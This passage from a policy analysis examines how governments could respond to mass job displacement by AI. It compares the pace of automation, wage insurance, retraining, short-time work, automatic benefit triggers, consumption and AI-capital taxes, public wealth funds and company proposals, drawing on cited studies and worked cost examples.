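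The lesson about speed from Britain's industrialisation depends on who is right. If Allen is, owners took most of the gains, and a slower transition would not by itself have spread them more evenly. It might even have prolonged the stagnation, because *Engels' pause* argues that owners drove growth by investing their profits. If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly partly because productivity did, and faster progress would have helped. Neither account suggests that British workers would have been better off if industrialisation had taken longer.

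Automation of American telephone exchanges was slow nationally but sudden locally. Automatic exchanges had existed since the 1890s, but the telephone company AT&T only replaced operators in over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), which Fan cites, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that automated at different times. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women, and automation eliminated most of that work. But the next generation of young women was just as likely to be employed, because clerical and service jobs grew.

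The women who were already operators did worse, and ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. AT&T took two decades to automate half of the network, but an operator could lose her job on the day her exchange changed over. Levy Yeyati's model similarly describes a whole country, and its smooth curve could be made up of thousands of sudden changes at individual employers.

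Much of the adjustment in such cases comes from young people choosing different work. Similarly, in US regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, employment recovered after 2010 almost entirely because young adults and immigrants took their first US jobs there. Automation would have to take about 40 years, far longer than even the slow path, for the hypothetical country to adjust entirely through retirement and new entrants.

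A gradual decline limits the damage for most people. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* finds that workers in shrinking occupations mostly contained their losses, but those who had earned the least in their occupation lost up to 8 to 11% of their career earnings.

A slower transition isn't always better for the average worker, however. Grigsby and Zorzi (2026) model the move to clean energy in *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts*. In their model, completing the move in 2050 instead of 2060 would reduce workers' average losses but make the worst losses a fifth larger. The average loss probably falls partly because jobs in the growing industry would also appear sooner. AI may not create new jobs as reliably as clean energy does, so a faster AI transition is more likely to increase the worst losses than to reduce the average loss.

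*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, February 2026 draft) gives Henry Ford's Highland Park factory as an example of rapid change. After Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370%. Ford then more than doubled pay to $5 a day. The parallel with AI is weak, because Ford raised wages to keep workers he still needed, and an employer that has replaced its staff with AI has no such reason to raise them.

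### A later start or a slower pace

Starting later and going more slowly both postpone the gains from AI, but they affect displaced workers differently. If the hypothetical country began the fast path six years later, it would forgo about as much output as if it took the slow path now. But layoffs would still peak at 8.75 million a year, and if nothing else had changed, 8.2 million people would still leave the labour force. The slow path would prevent 5.7 million of those exits.

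A delay could even make the change faster by letting unused capability build up. If employers then adopted AI at the fast pace instead of the slow one, persistent exits would more than triple.

A later start helps if people use the time to prepare. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best policy when workers can save is to shield them from automation completely for about five years. That has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance and promising to introduce it gradually later, which lets workers save and move to safer jobs before their pay falls. The announcement matters as much as the delay, because people who don't know their jobs are at risk have no reason to save or retrain.

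A government can also use the time to expand adjustment capacity. In the February draft, Levy Yeyati calls capacity and speed complements, meaning that the more displaced workers a country can return to work, the faster it should automate. The hypothetical country would have to raise its capacity from 2.6 million to 8.75 million workers a year to handle the fast path's peak as well as it could handle the slow path's. A five-year delay would be long enough if capacity grew by 27% a year. At 5%, the rate Levy Yeyati tests, the increase would take about 24 years.

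## Choosing what to prepare and how early

A government that expects AI to displace millions of workers may want both cash relief and a national wealth fund, but only the cash relief can wait until the layoffs begin. In spring 2020, US relief payments started reaching people's bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed the law. Norway found oil in 1969, passed the law for its wealth fund in 1990 and paid the first money into it in 1996.

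| Measure | Time to set up | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments to households | Weeks | Hardship and a collapse in consumer spending |
| Better unemployment benefits, wage insurance | Months | Lost income, and probably some of the deaths |
| Training and job placement | Years | Persistent exit from the labour force |
| New taxes | Two years or more | A government that can't afford the other measures |
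| Public ownership of company shares | A decade or more to build up | Lasting loss of income and influence |

None of these would do much to prevent an engineered pandemic or keep an AI system under control, so a funder shouldn't count them as protection against misuse or rogue AI.

These times assume a competent administration. Singapore's prime minister gave details of a new benefit for jobseekers in August 2024, and applications opened the following April. In the United States, many states ran unemployment benefits in 2020 on computers too old to calculate a percentage of each person's pay. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to every recipient's benefit, and most recipients got more than they had earned at work.

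### What it costs to replace 60% of pay

The hypothetical country's average pay is $50,000, so replacing 60% of it costs $30,000 a year for each displaced worker. If the country's $5 trillion in wages is 60% of national income, then national income is about $8.3 trillion.

The government also loses tax revenue. If it collects 30% of wages but only 15% of the same money when it becomes profit, and doesn't tax the benefits, each displaced worker costs it another $7,500. The table assumes that nobody finds work during the year and that national income doesn't change.

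| Displaced workers | Benefits | Lost tax | Total as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.5% |
| 5 million | $150 billion | $37.5 billion | 2.3% |
| 10 million | $300 billion | $75 billion | 4.5% |

Even the cost in the last row, as a share of the economy, is slightly less than what the United States spends on Social Security. A rich country could pay it for a year or two by borrowing.

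Paying these benefits permanently would be much harder. If AI costs $15,000 for each worker it replaces, employers would save $350 billion a year by replacing 10 million workers, and the benefits would cost $300 billion a year. The government would have to tax away most of the savings or find the money elsewhere.

### What people do with a guaranteed income

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in two US states. Of these, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenAI funded $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

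People who got the larger sum worked one or two hours less a week than the control group, and their labour force participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Partners also worked less, so each dollar of payments left the household about 71 cents better off. Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Their well-being improved in the first year but then returned to the control group's level.

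These results are discouraging for anyone who hoped cash would help people move into better careers, but they are a weaker argument against supporting people displaced by AI. People working less is a problem when employers need staff, but if there are too few jobs, a person who stops looking makes it easier for others to find work.

The trial can't show what a national programme would do to prices, wages or taxes, and its participants generally hadn't recently lost a career. A national programme paying $12,000 a year to all 200 million people in the hypothetical country would cost $2.4 trillion, or 29% of national income. That is eight times the cost of replacing 60% of pay for 10 million workers, so a universal payment of this size makes sense only if far more than 10 million people have lost their incomes.

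### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers find a new job quickly only if they accept lower pay. Wage insurance temporarily makes up part of the difference. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over could get up to half of the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Under that formula, a clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $35,000 would get up to $7,500 a year, before any cap on total payments.

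In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age limit to measure the effect. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after. Disability benefits also become easier to qualify for at 50, which could distort the comparison, so they subtracted the difference at the same age among workers whose firms had applied to the programme and been turned down.

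Over the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. In four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers slightly too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The government recovered more through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue than it paid out in insurance.

This is the strongest result for any measure in this section, but the effect on employment faded to zero after four years, and eligible workers were no more likely to change industry. The younger workers were also entitled to training and longer unemployment benefits, so part of the difference may come from people taking jobs instead of courses. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found that the two options may have similar effects in the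 long run.

Scale is a bigger concern. If AI displaced millions of people at once, a clerk who took a job three months sooner might take it from another displaced clerk. The government would then pay for the insurance without saving much on benefits. Wage insurance would still replace some lost income, but only for two years, and earnings losses can last for decades.

### Retraining

Government investigators used to decide whether trade had caused a layoff, and so whether workers could join a programme offering training and benefits. Some investigators approved more applications than others, so Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* compares workers whose cases happened to reach lenient or strict ones. Among 300,000 workers, those accepted into the programme earned $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman attributes the sustained gains to the training rather than the benefits, but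 the gain shrank each year and was gone by the end of the decade.

Congress let the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme's authority to accept new workers lapse in July 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists commitment and speed as the first two principles for any successor, and the lapse is a good argument for both.

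The newest evidence on exposed occupations is more encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took federally funded training with similar people who got only job-search help. For trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain in earnings rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. That is $12,000 a year, almost as much as the $12,500 that a long-serving displaced worker in the hypothetical country would lose.

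A mass training programme would probably raise earnings by less than Hyman and colleagues estimate. The August 2025 version of their study includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three quarters after it, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then found no work. The gains also came mostly from the years when employers were shortest of staff, whereas mass displacement would leave too few jobs for the people seeking them. However, a review they cite of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programmes work better when unemployment is high, so the effect of a weak job market is unsettled. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training, so "learn to work with AI" may be poor advice for someone who has just lost an office job.

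Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic. They examined 23 million records from the same federal system and found that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of the wage gains may only reflect recovery from an unusually bad period. Hyman and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the gains they found to moves into less exposed occupations.

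The two studies measure exposure differently and cover different groups, which could explain the conflict. Both are compatible with training that helps some people a lot but doesn't move large numbers out of danger. Jacobs and Canedy found the highest success rates in employer-led programmes, notably apprenticeships, which can expand only as fast as employers want apprentices.

Private funding for training is starting on a small scale. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, has more than $500 million for training and is working with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). If training costs $10,000 per person, $500 million would cover 50,000 people.

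### Keeping people in their jobs

Germany pays firms to cut hours instead of staff. Under its short-time work scheme, the state replaces 60% of the net pay that employees lose, or 67% if they have children. In 2020 this cost about €22.1 billion.

Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, matched firms that used the scheme during the pandemic with similar firms that didn't. Employment was 3 to 4% higher at the firms that used it, but the difference disappeared soon after they left it. He calculates that the scheme saved up to 500,000 jobs in 2020 while supporting 8.75 million, so at most one supported job in 17 would have been lost without it. Each job saved cost at least €44,000, close to a year's full-time pay.

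Longer support seems to protect few extra jobs. In December 2012, Germany unexpectedly doubled the maximum period of short-time work from six months to twelve, but only for firms that had started it after June. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) compared workers at firms on either side of the June cutoff and found no sign that the extension prevented unemployment. Wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more over four years at the firms with longer support. The other firms had apparently kept their staff by holding pay down, so the extension worked mainly as a wage subsidy.

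Short-time work suits temporary shocks. When AI has taken over a clerk's work, paying the clerk to wait for that work to return only delays the search for another job. Germany also has a smaller scheme for restructuring firms, which fits this case better. A version for AI could spread layoffs over a longer period, provided firms had to use the time to train workers or place them elsewhere.

Every measure here works best if it is set up before it is needed, a lesson that comes from short-time work. Björn Brey and Matthias Hertweck compared rich countries during the recession of 2007 to 2009 and found that only those that already had a short-time work scheme got its full benefit.

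### Benefits that start automatically

A government can write a response into law before it knows whether it will need one. The law specifies an indicator, a threshold, a payment and a rule for ending the payments. When the indicator crosses the threshold, payments begin without another vote. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) lists safety nets of this kind among OpenAI's proposals.

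The United States already has a basic form of automatic aid. A state's unemployed workers can get up to 13 more weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low for the previous year.

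Both triggers could miss displacement by AI, because employers can shrink their workforces by hiring fewer people. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 3.9% by 2030, or about 2 million office jobs in the hypothetical country. But unemployment reaches only 4.6%, compared with an actual US rate of 4.2% in June 2026. A rise of 0.4 points over three and a half years would not set off Sahm's trigger.

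The payments could also fail to reach people who need them. US unemployment insurance requires a record of earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing even if the trigger works. And a trigger that compares unemployment with the previous two years switches off when unemployment stays high, because the rate is no longer above its recent level. That is tolerable in a short recession but a serious flaw if the jobs are not coming back.

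A better design would add an indicator for hiring, such as the employment rate of people in their early twenties, and pay registered jobseekers whether or not they had worked before. It would continue support until employment recovered, not just until it stopped falling. The added indicator would cause more false alarms, because young people's employment also falls when more of them go to university. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends money to people who are out of work, but it could do a lot if it raised taxes in the middle of an ordinary recession. Legislators should therefore make the payments automatic but require a vote to raise taxes.

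### What to tax when wages shrink

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from wages. In the hypothetical country, a 30% tax on wages that make up 60% of national income raises 18% of national income. If wages fell to 20% of national income, the same tax would raise 6%, and doubling the rate would raise only 12%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as labour's share of output approaches zero, so does the maximum share of output that a wage tax can raise.

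They recommend relying on consumption taxes first. Someone who earns $1,000 and pays a 25% tax on purchases can buy goods priced at $800 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20% of their wages. But the consumption tax also taxes people who live on wealth they already own. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate *t* is equivalent to a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on both wages and initial wealth.

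Consumption taxes have a reputation for hurting the poor, who spend most of what they have. Korinek and Lockwood would return the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. With a 25% tax and a $10,000 payment, someone who bought goods worth $20,000 before tax would pay $5,000 in tax and come out $5,000 ahead, while someone who bought $400,000 worth would pay $100,000 in tax.

The two economists distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, from rent, which is any profit above that. Taxing the normal return discourages people from building data centres, but taxing rent does not, because the investment would still be worth making. So a tax on AI chips or on firms' use of AI would be a poor way to raise money at this stage, while a tax on the exceptional profits of a dominant AI company could be a good one. The automation tax in the layoff-trap model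 is meant to change what employers do rather than to raise money, so it raises less money the better it works.

Consumption taxes would fail in turn if AI systems used most resources for their own growth, for example by building data centres that run AI to build more data centres. People would then consume only a small part of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to managing a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. On $10 trillion of AI capital, that would raise $400 billion a year, enough to replace 60% of pay for 13 million people. The model doesn't cover whether a government could still collect the tax from owners who had become that powerful.

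### Owning a share instead

A government can also buy shares in advance. Their value should rise if AI transforms the economy, as revenue from wage taxes falls. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will earn little, but the country will have fewer displaced workers to support. Korinek and Lockwood regard this as insurance against uncertainty about which will happen.

Building a useful fund takes time. If the hypothetical country saved 1% of national income, or $83 billion, every year for ten years and earned 6% a year, it would have $1.1 trillion. Spending 4% of that each year would provide $44 billion, enough to replace 60% of pay for 1.5 million people. If AI had tripled the fund's value, spending the same 4% would support 4.4 million.

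The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI companies' profits low, as it did for investors in Britain's railways. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would be safer than one that owned only AI companies, because other companies would keep some of the savings from AI as profit. If competition forced companies to pass nearly all the savings on to customers, the government would still need the consumption tax.

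### Countries that lose the work but host no AI companies

These tax plans work best for a country where the AI companies and their owners are based. Korinek lists global disparities among the main policy challenges of AGI, and the table for the hypothetical country illustrates how large they could be. It assumes that AI replaces one million workers at $15,000 each, with wages taxed at 30% and profits at 15%.

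| Where the money goes | Lost tax per year | Lost national income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Local employers use local AI | $7.5 billion | None |
| Local employers buy AI from abroad | $9.75 billion | $15 billion |
| Foreign customers replace the country's workers with AI | $15 billion | $50 billion |

The last row describes countries that sell office work to the rest of the world. In the Philippines, call centres and similar businesses employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, roughly 8% of national output. If an American bank replaced a Manila call centre with AI, the bank would keep the saving in the United States, and the Philippines would lose the wages, tax and foreign currency. Filipino workers who lose their jobs can receive unemployment benefit for two months at most.

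A poor country that loses jobs to foreign AI can tax what its residents spend on foreign AI services, as it taxes other imports. But residents who have lost their incomes don't spend much. The country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, although its government has little money to invest and more urgent uses for it. Countries that gain from AI could make up the shortfall with aid, but their voters would be dealing with job losses too.

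Poorer countries have some protection because wages are lower and more people do physical work. An AI that costs $15,000 a year doesn't replace a worker who earns $6,000. That protection disappears as AI gets cheaper, and it is weakest in the relatively well-paid office jobs that these countries have worked hardest to attract.

### What companies propose and what governments have enacted

In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page proposal, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Besides automatic safety nets, OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens, a four-day week and faster construction of the electricity grid (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). It also suggests higher taxes on top capital gains and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The targeted measures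 resemble a tax on rent. Higher capital gains taxes would also fall on normal returns, which Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing for now.

Anthropic followed in June with *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), which matches measures to the level of unemployment. Gizmodo reports that unemployment is 5% in the mildest scenario. For that case, Amodei describes wage insurance, training grants, looser occupational licensing and incentives for firms to retain and redeploy their workers. At 10%, the priority is expanded unemployment insurance, with extra support for particular sectors and for basic needs. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, new taxes and payments resembling a basic income come only with unprecedented unemployment.

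That order makes sense for spending but is risky for taxes. A country that waited for unprecedented unemployment before designing a new tax would go through the worst years of the crisis without the revenue. The thresholds also have the same weakness as automatic triggers, since Anthropic's substantial scenario never reaches 5%.

Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has also pledged $350 million to work on solutions, and Fortune reports that $200 million of this is for research on policies and trials. Both companies would profit from the automation whose effects they want governments to manage. Officials should still consider their ideas, but look closely at which costs the companies offer to bear and when.

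Other proposals come from legislators, candidates and researchers. Brookings describes plans to tax AI use directly, spread share ownership and stop the tax code from unintentionally encouraging automation. The Century Foundation has proposed reviving the idea behind Trade Adjustment Assistance to cover everyone who permanently loses a job to trade, technology or government policy. Workers displaced by technology would qualify if their occupation was on an official list of those affected. Using a list would be quicker than investigating each layoff, but the list would have to be updated as AI advanced, and it would not help people who were never hired. Covering all permanently displaced workers, whatever the cause, would remove the need to prove that AI was responsible.

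In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related job cuts to the Labor Department every quarter, including posts they leave unfilled. The reports would help fill the gap in the data on hiring.

Enacted measures are much more modest. The US tax law of July 2025 created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% return, that grows to about $3,400 by age 18. Amodei notes in his proposals that such accounts can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies, although US index funds include companies like Nvidia and Microsoft. The same law opened federal student grants to job training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. New York State now asks employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause.

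The 2025 law also permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning supports this in principle, because the immediate deduction avoids taxing normal returns. But employers pay payroll tax on workers and not on machines, so the tax system still favours automation.

### Preparing without knowing the date

AGI might arrive within two years or not for decades, and a government has to choose now which measures to start. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses US federal debt under several combinations of faster growth, inequality, job displacement and a shift of income towards capital. This is better than planning for one forecast, because faster growth would help public finances while a shift from wages to profits would probably hurt them. The table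 compares the main measures in a similar way. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | If AGI comes around 2030 | If AGI comes after 2045 | Cost if mass displacement never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit system that can pay a share of past earnings | Essential | Useful in every recession until then | Small |
| Wage insurance | Helps at first, then too few jobs | Works well | Little or none |
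| More training and job placement | Hard to expand in time | Works well while jobs remain | Unused places |
| Stronger consumption taxes | Needed almost at once | Useful | Small |
| Public fund | Too little time to build up | Large enough to matter | Depends on returns |
| Universal basic income | Possibly necessary | Poor value until wages fall | Very large |

Benefit systems, wage insurance and consumption taxes are worth preparing under any forecast. Starting a universal basic income now would be worthwhile only if AGI came soon and replaced most work. A public fund would help more if AGI came late, as would wage insurance and training, even though people usually propose the fund as a response to short timelines.

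The main objection to starting early is that programmes outlive their purpose. West Germany began supporting its coal mines against cheaper fuels in the late 1950s, and the last hard coal mine closed in 2018. A retraining agency set up for an AI crisis that never came would still have staff, contractors and a local member of parliament to defend it. Designing a programme too soon also means guessing which jobs AI will take. A programme designed in 2015 might well have retrained lorry drivers as programmers, even though AI can now write software.

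But governments more often seem to act too late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that major innovations in public finance, such as the welfare state and the modern income tax, were sometimes belated responses to economic change. In the press release for "We Must Act Now", published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That is true of a wealth fund or a new tax, but less true of cash payments, which governments managed to improvise during the pandemic.

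Preparing a programme is also much cheaper than running it. Suppose the hypothetical country could spend $5 billion on a benefit system able to pay 60% of past earnings. Without it, the government would have to pay everyone a flat sum, as Congress did in 2020, and might set it high enough to match average pay. For 10 million displaced workers, that would cost $100 billion more over six months. The new system would be worth building if the chance of such a crisis were above 5%. (The extra $100 billion would go to households and so would not be wasted, but the government would not have chosen to spend it that way.)

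Training is the hardest case, because keeping instructors on standby costs money. In Levy Yeyati's model, raising adjustment capacity from 1.3 million to 2.6 million workers a year prevents about 5.2 million persistent exits on the slow path and 6.1 million on the fast one. If each extra training place costs $10,000, the total is $13 billion a year, or $195 billion over fifteen years. On the slow path, that is about $37,500 per prevented exit, equal to fifteen months of benefits at 60% of pay. This assumes that every place returns someone to work, which the evidence on retraining doesn't support. If only one in three did, the cost per prevented exit would be about $112,500, still less than four years of benefits.
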